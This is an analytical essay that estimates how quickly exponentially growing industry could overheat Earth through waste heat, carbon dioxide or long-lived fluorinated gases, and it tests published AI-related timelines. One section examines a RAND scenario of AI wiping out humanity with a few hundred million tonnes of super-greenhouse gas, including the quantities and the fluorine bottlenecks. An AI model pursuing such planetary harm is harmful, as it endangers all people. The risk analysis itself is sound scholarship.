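An economy that doubled every year could warm the planet even if it burned no fossil fuel, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as waste heat. A motor turns some of its energy into heat at once through friction, and the rest becomes heat when whatever it moves comes to a stop. Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

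### The energy balance

At a steady temperature, Earth radiates as much energy as it receives:

σT⁴ = S(1 − α)/4 + P/A

The left side is the radiation from each square metre of a body at temperature T, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. On the right, S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere (1,361 watts per square metre), α is the fraction Earth reflects (0.3), P is the power industry adds and A is Earth's area. When P is zero, T is 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature Earth appears to have from space. The surface is warmer, averaging about 288 kelvin, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the heat it gives off.

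P/A is a radiative forcing, a change in Earth's energy balance measured in watts per square metre. Some climatologists reserve that term for changes in sunlight and infrared radiation, but the arithmetic is the same. Present waste heat of 20 terawatts, spread over Earth's 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, comes to 0.04 watts per square metre, the figure Balbi and Lingam also use.

For modest changes, the warming that eventually offsets a forcing is

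ΔT = P/(λA)

Here λ is the extra heat that each square metre of the planet sheds per degree of warming. If nothing else changed as Earth warmed, λ would be about 3.8 watts per square metre per degree. The real value is lower because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C, which puts λ at roughly 1.3.

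By this rule, the waste heat of all human activity today warms the planet by about 0.03 °C. Warming it by 10 °C would take 13 watts per square metre, or about 6.6 petawatts. That is some 350 times present energy use, or 8.4 doublings. The power required would be 8 petawatts if doubling carbon dioxide causes as little as 2.5 °C of warming, and 5 petawatts if it causes as much as 4 °C, a difference of less than one doubling of energy use.

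### Where the linear estimate fails

The value of λ comes from studies of a few degrees of warming, and it may not hold at ten or twenty. Simulations of the distant future can test this, because the Sun is slowly brightening and stronger sunlight adds heat much as industry would. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) ran a three-dimensional climate model at several levels of sunlight until the temperature settled. The table uses their runs with carbon dioxide held at 400 parts per million. It converts each increase in sunlight into the industrial power that would add the same heat, assuming that Earth still reflects 30% of sunlight.

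| Increase in sunlight | Equivalent added power | Multiple of present energy use | Warming in the model | Warming by the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 5.3 petawatts | 280 | 7.9 °C | 8.1 °C |
| 8.1% | 9.8 petawatts | 520 | 12.0 °C | 14.8 °C |
| 14.3% | 17 petawatts | 910 | 21.5 °C | 26 °C |
| 20% | 24 petawatts | 1,280 | 60.4 °C | 37 °C |

The linear rule is accurate for warming of about 8 °C and somewhat overstates warming up to about 20 °C, but beyond that it greatly understates it. Between the last two rows, the added power rises by only 40%, but the average surface temperature rises from 36 °C to 75 °C. Haqq-Misra and Wolf consider 50 °C too hot for most land plants and 65 °C too hot for all of them.

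Sunlight is an imperfect match for industrial heat because it falls mostly on the tropics, while machines could be anywhere, and the two would affect clouds differently. The older, simpler models that Haqq-Misra and Wolf tested also gave more warming than their own model for the same increase in sunlight, and the two researchers do not claim that their model is right in every respect. But the table supports using the linear rule for the first 10 °C and distrusting it well before 60 °C.

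Beyond some level of heating, there may be no livable temperature at which the planet's energy budget balances. A hot, wet atmosphere becomes so opaque to infrared that only its upper layers radiate to space. Those layers stay at about the same temperature however hot the surface gets, so the planet's heat loss levels off. If the planet gains more heat than this maximum, its oceans evaporate completely, which is called a runaway greenhouse. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026) gives published values of 280 to 310 watts per square metre for the maximum on an Earth-mass planet. The paper studies planets heated from within by their stars' gravity and treats this internal heat as equivalent to absorbed starlight. Heat from a fusion reactor can be treated the same way.

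Earth now absorbs about 238 watts per square metre, so the gap to the runaway threshold is 42 to 72 watts per square metre, or 21 to 37 petawatts. Energy use would reach that after 10 or 11 doublings from its present level. This estimate of the gap is crude, because air holding more water vapour absorbs more sunlight and clouds might reflect more or less of it. Estimates of the threshold as an increase in sunlight vary widely. Kane and Miles use 6%, and *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) cites 10.7% and 41%. It also describes simulations in which clouds hold off the runaway, although in some of these the clouds disappear as the planet keeps warming.

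Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite two other three-dimensional models, in which Earth loses its oceans 1.1 billion and 2.19 billion years from now. By their formula for the Sun's brightening, sunlight would then be about 10% and 22% stronger, an increase equivalent to 12 and 27 petawatts of industrial heat. These two amounts differ by about a factor of two, which is about one year's growth for an industry that doubles every year.

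### Which energy adds heat

Fission, fusion and burning fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so all of it counts towards P. Power that satellites collect in space and beam to the ground also counts, unless the sunlight they collect would have reached Earth anyway.

Few of these sources could supply 6.6 petawatts for long. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) estimate in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that the world's remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 640,000 exajoules, counting only the energy that today's types of reactor can extract from the uranium. Using 6.6 petawatts would exhaust these fuels in three years. Heating the planet by 10 °C and keeping it there would therefore take fusion, beamed power or far more thorough use of nuclear fuel. The deuterium in seawater, a heavy form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel, holds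 more than twenty million times as much energy as the other fuels combined, but no commercial fusion plant exists yet.

Solar panels on the ground add heat to the Earth system if they reflect less sunlight than the ground they cover. Balbi and Lingam account for this by treating panels as a change in α, the planet's reflectivity. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026), an essay on the heat that computing gives off, calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they redirect heat already flowing through the Earth system. That is nearly true of wind, but it is true of solar only if the panels don't lower α.

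How much a solar farm heats the planet depends on the site. Suppose a sunny desert receives an average of 200 watts per square metre and reflects 35% of it, while a dark panel reflects 10%. Each square metre covered by panels then absorbs an extra 50 watts. The lightweight panels in Binder's design would deliver about 40 watts of electricity per square metre. A nuclear plant delivering the same power would release about 120 watts of heat, because it converts only about a third of its heat into electricity. The desert solar farm would therefore heat the planet roughly 40% as much as the nuclear plant, and somewhat less in practice, because the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. Panels over dark forest or open water would add almost no heat.

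Most of the 6 petawatts given earlier as the ceiling for panels on all of Earth's land would be sunlight that the land already absorbs, so the panels would cause much less warming than the 10 °C that 6.6 petawatts of added heat would bring. If the panels reflected ten percentage points less light than the land beneath them, they would add at most about 3 petawatts, enough for 4 to 5 °C. Lighter-coloured panels, or bright surfaces elsewhere, would reduce the warming further.

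### How quickly the surface responds

These temperatures are the ones at which the planet would eventually settle. On the way there, the ocean takes up most of the added heat, and the delay this causes is called thermal inertia. If C is the heat capacity of whatever has to warm up, the temperature changes according to

C(dΔT/dt) = P − λAΔT

With constant power, the surface completes about 63% of its eventual warming in a response time of C/(λA). The heat capacity C depends on how much of the ocean absorbs heat. Wind and waves mix roughly the top 70 metres, while the deep ocean exchanges water with the surface over centuries. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, use an effective value based on historical data. They associate it with the mixed upper layer, but it equals the heat capacity of about 320 metres of ocean.

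| Water that warms | Heat capacity (joules per °C) | Response time | Initial warming at 6.6 petawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 70 metres | 1.0 × 10²³ | 5 years | 2 °C a year |
| About 320 metres | 4.8 × 10²³ | 23 years | 0.4 °C a year |
| Whole ocean | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 270 years | 0.04 °C a year |

The real ocean combines the behavior of all three rows, with a quick response in the first years and a slow one that lasts centuries. Land warms faster than sea, and districts full of machinery would warm faster still.

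An industry that keeps growing gets further ahead of the thermometer. If P grows exponentially at rate r, then after a while the warming at any moment is

ΔT = P/(λA + rC)

The extra term, rC, is heat that the ocean is still absorbing. Counting only the top 70 metres of ocean gives the fastest plausible warming of the sea surface. If energy use starts at its present level and doubles every year, the surface warms by 10 °C after about 10.6 years, when the industry is adding 29 petawatts. It would have passed 6.6 petawatts two years earlier. By the time people measured 10 °C of warming, the power might already be above the runaway threshold.

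With doubling every two weeks, the industry reaches 6.6 petawatts in four months, but the same warming takes about seven. By then the industry would be releasing some 600 petawatts, nearly five times the sunlight Earth absorbs. At that speed, thermal inertia adds more than six doublings, and a ceiling on power would delay the warming further.

The same heat capacity counts against claims that the climate could become lethal within days. Warming the top 70 metres of the ocean by 10 °C takes about 10²⁴ joules. A power source equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs would need more than three months to supply that much energy. The air alone holds far less heat, about as much per degree as three metres of seawater, so it could warm sooner if the heat stayed in it.

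Waste heat also differs from carbon dioxide in that it stops when the machines stop. The upper ocean would then begin to cool within years, though heat already in the deep ocean would take much longer to escape.

### Boiling the oceans

The ocean averages about 4 °C. Heating all of it to 100 °C takes 5.4 × 10²⁶ joules. Evaporating it then takes another 3.2 × 10²⁷ joules, almost six times as much.

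If an industry released 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, as much as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and none of that heat escaped, the ocean would reach boiling point in about 140 years and evaporate over the next 830. The boiling point would rise as steam built up and increased the pressure, but this would change the total energy required by only roughly a fifth.

Some of the heat would escape. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites two models of steam atmospheres in which outgoing radiation stays near 276 or 293 watts per square metre up to surface temperatures of at least 1,750 kelvin. If sunlight and industry each supplied 238 watts per square metre, 183 to 200 would remain to heat and evaporate the water. Evaporating it all would then take around 1,200 years.

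An industry could use much less power if it only had to start a runaway greenhouse and sunlight supplied part of the heat. *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM* (2023) simulated this sequence in a three-dimensional climate model, raising the sunlight in steps until a runaway began and then holding it constant while the ocean evaporated. If Earth gained 10 watts per square metre more than it lost to space, heating and evaporating its ocean would take about 23,000 years. The industry would have to keep running for as long as its heat was needed to keep the planet above the runaway threshold.

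Boiling the ocean in a single year would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ watts, six million times present energy use. That is about 230,000 watts for each square metre of the planet, more than 60% of the flux at which Kane and Miles expect a surface to become permanently molten. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the ocean's deuterium could supply enough energy to boil the ocean some 4,000 times. The obstacle is building enough reactors and running them on a planet this hot.

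People would die early in this warming. If waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight, the top 70 metres of the sea would warm by about 0.1 °C a day, or 10 °C in a little over three months. Average surface temperatures could pass the 50 °C limit for most land plants within a year or two, more than a century before the deep ocean came near boiling. The surface could also become hot enough to melt rock before the ocean had completely evaporated. According to *The evolutionary divergence of Mars, Venus and Earth* (2024), a steam atmosphere of 30 bar is enough to allow this. About 11% of the ocean's water would supply that much steam.

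### Timetables from exponential growth

Several authors have turned the energy balance into a date, and their answers differ mainly because they assume different growth rates.

Balbi and Lingam consider any Earth-like planet with a technological civilisation whose energy use grows exponentially. They track the warming through 6 °C and 12 °C to a surface temperature of about 330 kelvin, or 57 °C. They find that if energy use grows by around 1% a year, the planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, even if the civilisation runs on starlight.

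The simpler rules used here give results consistent with that. If sources that add heat grew by 1% a year from today's energy use, they would bring 6 °C of eventual warming after about 540 years, 12 °C after 600 and 57 °C at the surface after roughly 700. If they doubled every year, the same three levels would arrive after about 8, 9 and 10 years, plus a year or two for the ocean to warm. A figure like 1,000 years seems safe largely because it assumes growth of only 1% a year.

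*The outer limits* (2022) reports a similar calculation by the physicist Thomas Murphy, based on historical growth in energy use. Murphy assumed that this growth, tenfold each century, would continue and found that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. He said explicitly that the calculation showed only that such growth cannot continue and was not a prediction.

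Nachtrieb, of the MIT Sloan School of Business, and Smith, of the rocket company Blue Origin, apply the same idea to AI. They define a "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C, and calculate the time to reach it as

t = k/r

where k is about 10. Growth of 1% a year gives 1,000 years, and 15% gives 67.

Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 67 years to the boiling point is based on the whole world's energy use, 633 exajoules a year, growing at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand. At that rate, energy use doubles every 4.6 years. AI used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 1.6 exajoules. If only AI's use grew at 15% a year, it would take about 40 years to reach 633 exajoules, and the boiling point would be about 107 years away. Both cases use a much slower growth rate than the yearly doubling Binder and Forethought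 consider possible under full automation.

Their physics errs in the other direction. They get k = 10 by starting the planet at 255 kelvin, the temperature at which it radiates to space, instead of the 288 kelvin at its surface. Starting at 288 would shorten the time to 62 years. More seriously, they assume that heat escapes as freely as it would from a planet without a greenhouse effect. Reaching their Kelvin limit would therefore take about 430 petawatts, at least eleven times the published estimates for a runaway greenhouse. If an industry's heat output began at their starting point and grew at their 15%, it would reach 6.6 petawatts in 39 years and the runaway range in 46 to 50, before allowing for thermal inertia.

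A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), objects more simply that 67 years is an upper bound, since people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C. The post also misreads the 633 exajoules as demand from data centres alone, which shows how easily readers can mistake the figure for a forecast about AI.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu give a far shorter time, writing that heat from human activity will push the planet past critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years without radical intervention. They propose adding AI's heat to the nine "planetary boundaries" that environmental scientists already use.

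The world is about 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. Multiplying that gap by the heat capacity used in the calculation gives a remaining buffer of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. Earth currently absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it emits, which adds 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. At that rate, the buffer would be used up in 6.5 years.

Almost none of that heat comes from AI. The electricity AI uses amounts to about 0.01% of the yearly imbalance, and all human energy use, at 0.04 watts per square metre, would account for about 3%. The rest comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which keep sunlight's warmth from escaping, and from the recent decline in sunlight-reflecting pollution. Zhu and Zhu also name carbon emissions as the main driver of the imbalance and call AI's heat "currently a minor factor". Their figure of 6.5 years assumes no growth in AI at all. Yet they describe the whole imbalance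 as waste heat that Earth has failed to emit, which makes warming caused mainly by greenhouse gases look as if it were caused by heat from computers.

They add a faster scenario, in which uncontrolled growth in computing uses up the buffer in 4 to 5 years. That would require new waste heat to average between 200 and 430 terawatts from the first day, or 11 to 23 times the rate at which people now use energy. Even if the world economy's energy use doubled every year starting tomorrow, it would average only about nine times today's level over the next five years.

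The 6.5-year figure is doubtful even as an estimate of greenhouse warming. It implies that the surface is warming by 0.46 °C a decade, while the measured rate in recent decades has been about 0.2 to 0.3 °C. Some of the heat goes deeper into the ocean than the calculation assumes. Zhu and Zhu also treat 1.5 °C of warming as a point beyond which ecological collapse may become irreversible. Governments adopted this limit as a target for reducing damage. The risk of abrupt changes grows with warming, but nobody has shown that the global ecosystem collapses at 1.5 °C.

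### A power limit for nanomachinery

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, used waste heat to estimate the maximum mass of nanorobots the world could run at once. He took 10¹⁵ watts, or one petawatt, as a fairly liberal ceiling on all heat from human activity, and noted speculation among climatologists that 2 petawatts might melt the polar ice caps. He assumed that active nanorobots would dissipate about 10 kilowatts per kilogram. At one petawatt, the ceiling would be 10¹¹ kilograms of active nanorobots, or 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people.

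A slightly larger allowance of 16 kilograms per person would give off 1.6 petawatts, or 3.1 watts per square metre. By the linear rule, that would eventually warm the planet by about 2.4 °C. It would change the climate about as much as a large rise in carbon dioxide, and the ice sheets would shrink, but slowly. Melting the ice on Greenland and Antarctica takes about 9 × 10²⁴ joules, and 1.6 petawatts would take about 180 years to supply that much heat even if all of it went into the ice.

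Sixteen kilograms per person is very little material. The whole stock would weigh as much as humanity digs up and harvests in about 13 hours. Powering it would be harder, since 1.6 petawatts is more than 80 times what the world uses today. The limit also applies only to running machines whose energy is new to the planet. Machines powered by sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway could be far more numerous before they warmed the planet. In 2000, Freitas extended the heat limit to machines that copy themselves from living matter.

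Freitas argued that planetary engineering could not get around the limit. Removing every greenhouse gas would raise the limit at most 10- to 20-fold and would wreck the existing ecology, and he rejected giant sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis. He thought the only lasting solution was to move into space. His objection to sunshades is too strong for a small one. By the energy balance, blocking about 1% of sunlight would offset more than a petawatt of waste heat, although regional climates would still change.

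### Moving industry off the planet

A factory or data centre far from Earth can radiate its heat into space without warming the ground, so the limits on P do not apply to it. Balbi and Lingam include this among the options for a growing civilisation. Computing is the best suited to such a move, because its results can be sent back by radio signals that carry almost no energy. Nachtrieb and Smith note that companies are already planning data centres in orbit, and that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of them.

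They cite the natural vacuum as a source of free cooling. Zhu and Zhu disagree, arguing that radiating heat in a vacuum is inefficient and that launches use too much energy for orbital computing to relieve the planet. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away, but a flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides combined. A solar panel in orbit that converts a quarter of the light makes about 340 watts of electricity per square metre. Each square metre of panel therefore needs roughly 0.4 square metres of radiator, or somewhat more when sunlight or heat from Earth falls on the radiator. This adds weight and expense but does not rule out orbital computing.

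The energy needed for launch is a bigger drawback. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes at least 33 megajoules, slightly more than the thermodynamic minimum for making a kilogram of aluminium, and today's rockets burn fuel containing roughly ten times that energy. Until factories in space could build most of their own equipment, making and launching it would still release heat on Earth.

The share of a satellite's waste heat that reaches Earth also depends on its orbit. From 500 kilometres up, Earth fills about 30% of the sky, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat towards the planet. From geostationary orbit, at 36,000 kilometres, the share is under 1%. But energy sent down for use on the ground warms Earth whatever orbit it comes from. A swarm of collectors in high orbit that beamed 6.6 petawatts to machines on the ground would warm Earth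 by 10 °C, as would the same power from fusion.

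## Adding greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases warm a planet by slowing the escape of energy that sunlight already supplies, whereas waste heat adds energy. A fairly small mass of gas can therefore hold back a very large flow of heat.

### Carbon dioxide today

*Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest annual accounting of the world's carbon, projects a carbon dioxide concentration of 427.7 parts per million for 2026, compared with about 278 in 1750. The Global Carbon Project expects people to emit 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. Of this, 38.2 billion tonnes come from fossil sources, and most of the rest comes from clearing and degrading forests and from burning peat. A tonne of carbon makes 3.664 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the total contains 11.8 billion tonnes of carbon and the fossil part 10.4 billion.

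Adding one part per million of carbon dioxide to the air takes 2.124 billion tonnes of carbon, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). If all of this year's emissions stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by 5.6 parts per million. It will instead rise by about 2.2, because the ocean and growing plants take up the rest. Over the decade to 2024, half of all emissions stayed in the air, while the ocean absorbed 29% and the land 21%. The share that stays in the air varies a lot from year to year. It was 68% in 2024, when the El Niño weather pattern had weakened uptake on land, and 38% in 2025.

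### The logarithmic rule

Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide traps a little less heat than the one before. At the wavelengths it absorbs best, the gas already blocks nearly all the infrared radiation leaving the surface, so additional gas works mainly at the edges of those bands. The radiative forcing therefore depends on the ratio of the new concentration, C, to the old one, C₀:

F = 5.3 ln(C/C₀)

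The coefficient of 5.3 agrees with a review of greenhouse gas strengths. *Updated Global Warming Potentials and Radiative Efficiencies of Halocarbons* (Hodnebrog, Aamaas and colleagues, 2020) gives the effect of one extra part per million of carbon dioxide as 0.0129 watts per square metre when the air already holds 409.8 parts per million. Under a logarithmic rule, that effect equals the coefficient divided by the concentration, so the coefficient is 0.0129 × 409.8, or about 5.3.

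Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, whether the concentration rises from 278 to 556 parts per million or from 1,000 to 2,000. The figure of 4 watts used for waste heat also includes quick adjustments in clouds and the lower atmosphere. If each doubling eventually causes 3 °C of warming, staying at today's concentration would eventually cause about 1.9 °C. Friedlingstein and colleagues estimate that human-caused warming had reached 1.36 °C by 2024.

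### A fossil-fuelled industry that doubles every year

Suppose that an automated industry runs on coal, oil and gas, and that fossil emissions double every year from their present level. How much of the carbon would stay in the air? The ocean and land now absorb about 7 billion tonnes a year, roughly 2% of the 314 billion tonnes by which the air exceeds its pre-industrial carbon content. If uptake keeps to that 2% while emissions grow at a rate r, the share that remains in the air settles at

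r/(r + 0.02)

For emissions growing by 2% a year, close to their average growth over much of the past century, the formula gives one half as the share of carbon that stays in the air, in line with what scientists observe. For yearly doubling, r is 0.693 and the share is 97%. Sinks would remove little of the carbon because most of it would have been emitted in the past year or two. The dates in the table are therefore based on all of it staying in the air. If only half stayed, each date would come about a year later.

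| Concentration (parts per million) | Carbon to add (billion tonnes) | Time needed | Emissions by then (billion tonnes of carbon a year) | Eventual warming above pre-industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 (twice pre-industrial) | 273 | 4.3 years | 200 | 3 °C |
| 855 (twice today's) | 908 | 5.9 years | 640 | 4.9 °C |
| 1,112 (four times pre-industrial) | 1,450 | 6.6 years | 1,020 | 6 °C |
| 1,711 (four times today's) | 2,725 | 7.5 years | 1,900 | 7.9 °C |

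At today's constant rate of emissions, with half staying in the air, doubling the present concentration would take about 150 years.

Known reserves of coal, oil and gas would run out partway down the table. They contain an estimated 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon at the low end and nearly 2,000 billion at the high end. An industry doubling every year would burn the lower amount in around 6.1 years and the higher amount in 7. Carbon dioxide would peak at roughly 900 to 1,300 parts per million, which is more than double today's concentration but less than four times it.

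Reserves include only fuel that companies could extract profitably with present technology. Everything in the ground, including seams too thin or too deep to mine today, may hold 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon or more. Burning that much would eventually warm the planet by 10 to 13 °C above pre-industrial levels, depending on how much of the carbon the ocean absorbed. With yearly doubling, burning it all would take a little over nine years, though in practice opening up poor deposits would slow the industry down.

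The example is extreme, and current trends point the other way. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the conflict in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Solar, wind and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand. An industry planning more than six or seven doublings would have a strong reason to stop using fossil fuels early, because its mines would be nearly empty soon after it built them.

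### How far temperature lags behind

In the example, the carbon dioxide in the air would double from today's level before the surface had warmed much. Even if only the top 70 metres of the ocean absorbed heat, the sea surface would by then have warmed by about 0.8 °C of the 3 °C that the extra gas would eventually cause. By the time the concentration had quadrupled, the sea surface would have warmed by 1.8 °C of an eventual 6 °C. Thermal inertia matters more here than for today's emissions because half of the added gas would have been in the air for less than a year.

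The temperature after that depends on whether the concentration stays high. If emissions stopped when the reserves ran out, the ocean and land would keep absorbing carbon for centuries. Hodnebrog and colleagues calculate how much a kilogram of carbon dioxide warms the planet at various times after its release. For 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, their values give warming of 2.0 °C after 20 years, 1.7 °C after 50 and 1.5 °C after 100. Friedlingstein and colleagues use a simpler rule, 0.1 °C for every 180 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which also gives 2.0 °C.

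Both methods were built for much smaller and slower releases. A very large release would saturate the absorption bands, so each tonne would trap less heat, but it would also overload the carbon sinks, so more of each tonne would stay in the air. These errors partly cancel. A reasonable estimate is that burning the known reserves in six years would add 2 to 3 °C to existing warming. This would do immense damage, but large parts of the planet would remain cool enough to live in.

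### When waste heat overtakes carbon dioxide

At ordinary growth rates, carbon dioxide warms the planet far more than the heat released by burning the fuel, because only the gas accumulates. Very rapid growth leaves less time for it to do so. In the yearly-doubling example, if energy use rose in step with emissions, waste heat would reach about 2.3 watts per square metre by the time atmospheric carbon dioxide had doubled from today's level, compared with 3.7 from the added gas. Waste heat would exceed the contribution from the added gas during the eighth year.

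If the industry doubled every two weeks, atmospheric carbon dioxide would double in just under five months. By then the industry would be releasing 30 petawatts of heat, or about 59 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, some 16 times the forcing from the added carbon dioxide. With growth that fast, the industry's energy use would overheat the planet long before the greenhouse effect of its emissions became the main problem.

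### The fastest natural releases

Geologists often compare present emissions with the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a warming of roughly 5 °C about 56 million years ago. The carbon that entered the air and ocean probably came from volcanic activity and from stores in sediments, and estimates of the total range from about 3,000 billion tonnes to more than 10,000 billion. The release lasted thousands of years, and most estimates put its rate at around a billion tonnes a year or less. People now emit carbon at more than ten times that rate. An industry doubling every year would reach about 700 times the ancient rate by the time it used up the known reserves.

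Asteroid impacts can release carbon dioxide faster. The asteroid that struck Mexico 66 million years ago vaporised carbonate rock within minutes, releasing an estimated hundreds of billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. But that is only several years of present emissions, and dust and sulphur from the impact cooled the planet at first. No known natural event released trillions of tonnes within a decade.

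When carbon dioxide enters the sea over thousands of years, carbonate sediments on the sea floor dissolve and neutralise much of the acid. In a six-year release, acid would build up near the surface, where most marine life is, long before deep sediments could respond. Ancient warmings are therefore a poor guide to how living things would cope with a release this fast, though they still help show how much a given amount of carbon can warm the planet. The assumption that sinks absorb a steady 2% of the excess each year is also untested at such rates.

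### Gases that trap more heat per tonne

Some industrial gases, most of them containing fluorine, trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide. Many absorb infrared in the "window" at wavelengths of about 8 to 12 micrometres, where air is otherwise fairly transparent and much of the surface's radiation escapes. Many of these gases last for thousands to tens of thousands of years in an atmosphere, according to *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues, 2024).

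Because these gases are scarce, their absorption bands are far from saturated, and their forcing rises in proportion to their concentration. The strength of each gas is measured by its radiative efficiency, in watts per square metre per part per billion. Hodnebrog and colleagues put the combined forcing from halocarbons (carbon compounds that contain fluorine, chlorine or similar elements) and other weak absorbers at 0.38 watts per square metre, about 18% of the forcing from carbon dioxide, even though these gases are present at only a few parts per billion or less.

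### Vermeer's few hundred megatons

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, made the best-known claim about these gases in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He thinks ordinary climate change could not cause extinction, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But he argues that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, would heat Earth until "there would be no environmental niche left for humanity". The article gives no calculation. The RAND report behind it also calls the scenario a true extinction threat, but says it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

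Published efficiencies allow a rough test. CFC-115, an old refrigerant that countries have phased out under the Montreal Protocol, has an efficiency of 0.25 watts per square metre per part per billion and an atmospheric lifetime of 540 years. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas, and a mole of CFC-115 weighs 154 grams, so one part per billion weighs 27 million tonnes. Three hundred million tonnes would bring the concentration to 11 parts per billion and the forcing to

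11 × 0.25 ≈ 2.8 watts per square metre

That would eventually warm the planet by about 2.1 °C, or by 2.4 °C with the climate sensitivity that Hodnebrog and colleagues use. People emit 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide every two and a half days. CFC-115 has more than 5,000 times the effect of carbon dioxide per tonne, but 300 million tonnes of it would still cause less forcing than doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

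The measured effect of the halocarbons now in the air supports the result. They produce a forcing of 0.38 watts per square metre, as much as about 40 million tonnes of CFC-115 would, and have warmed the planet by a few tenths of a degree. An extra 300 million tonnes of CFC-115 would therefore add between seven and eight times that forcing.

A few of these gases have two to three times the effect of CFC-115 per tonne. If forcing stayed proportional to the amount released, 300 million tonnes of them would eventually cause around 5 °C of warming, and 500 million tonnes, which also counts as "a few hundred", would cause 8 or 9 °C. Errors in these gases' radiative efficiencies matter less. The three laboratory measurements of CFC-115 that Hodnebrog and colleagues averaged imply efficiencies from 0.20 to 0.32 watts per square metre per part per billion, so 300 million tonnes would produce a forcing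 of 2.2 to 3.5 watts per square metre.

Warming of 5 to 9 °C would be catastrophic. It would make outdoor work deadly across much of the tropics for part of the year, wreck harvests and displace a large share of humanity. However, Earth's past suggests that warming would have to go well beyond 10 °C for heat alone to make the polar regions uninhabitable. About 50 million years ago, Earth was probably 10 to 15 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, and mammals and relatives of alligators lived in the Arctic. This doesn't prove that humanity would survive, because those ecosystems had far longer to adjust than people would have now and did not depend on a few staple crops.

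If 15 °C is the least warming that could do so, the forcing would have to be about 20 watts per square metre. Scaling the mass in proportion gives one to two billion tonnes, and the real requirement would be higher. Vermeer's figure therefore looks too low by a factor of at least two or three, and perhaps ten or more. He may have assumed a lower limit of habitability, and nobody has established exactly where that limit lies. His broader point holds up better, since even the corrected mass is tiny by the standards of planetary engineering. Two billion tonnes is about the mass of materials humanity now extracts in a week.

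### Output and raw materials

The chemical industry makes roughly a million tonnes of fluorinated gases a year, mostly refrigerants that break down within years or decades. It makes and emits much less of the gases that last for thousands of years, roughly tens of thousands of tonnes a year. At a million tonnes a year, making 300 million tonnes would take 300 years. If output started at that rate and doubled every year, making 300 million tonnes would take 7.7 years, and making two billion tonnes would take 10.4 years.

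Those times are less reliable than the ones for carbon dioxide. They assume that the sector grows no faster than the whole economy, but a small sector can grow much faster, as AI chips have. The world already makes other chemicals by the hundred million tonnes. Limits on industrial growth are therefore a weaker safeguard here than for any method that requires machines to process a large fraction of the air or ocean.

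The supply of fluorine is also an obstacle. Fluorine makes up more than 60% of CFC-115 by mass and a larger share of some other gases. Mines now produce ore containing about 5 million tonnes of fluorine a year, and known reserves hold roughly 150 million tonnes. Making 300 million tonnes of CFC-115 would take over 180 million tonnes of fluorine, which is more than the known reserves and more than 35 years of mining at the present rate. Making 2 billion tonnes would take about eight times the known reserves.

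This is an engineering bound rather than a physical one, because fluorine is more common in Earth's crust than copper and reserves tend to grow when demand rises. But an industry would have to spend years expanding mining enormously and diverting fluorine from its existing uses. Monitoring stations also measure many of these gases at parts per trillion, thousands of times below the concentrations in Vermeer's scenario.

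### Where simple scaling breaks down

As a gas blocks more of the radiation in its own bands, each additional tonne adds less forcing, as with carbon dioxide. Forcing therefore stops being proportional to concentration at high enough levels. Hodnebrog and colleagues limit the proportional rule to present-day concentrations, but 300 million tonnes of CFC-115 would reach about 20 times the concentration of today's most abundant halocarbon. The rule fails first for the strongest absorbers, so the extra warming attributed to them is the least reliable part of the estimate.

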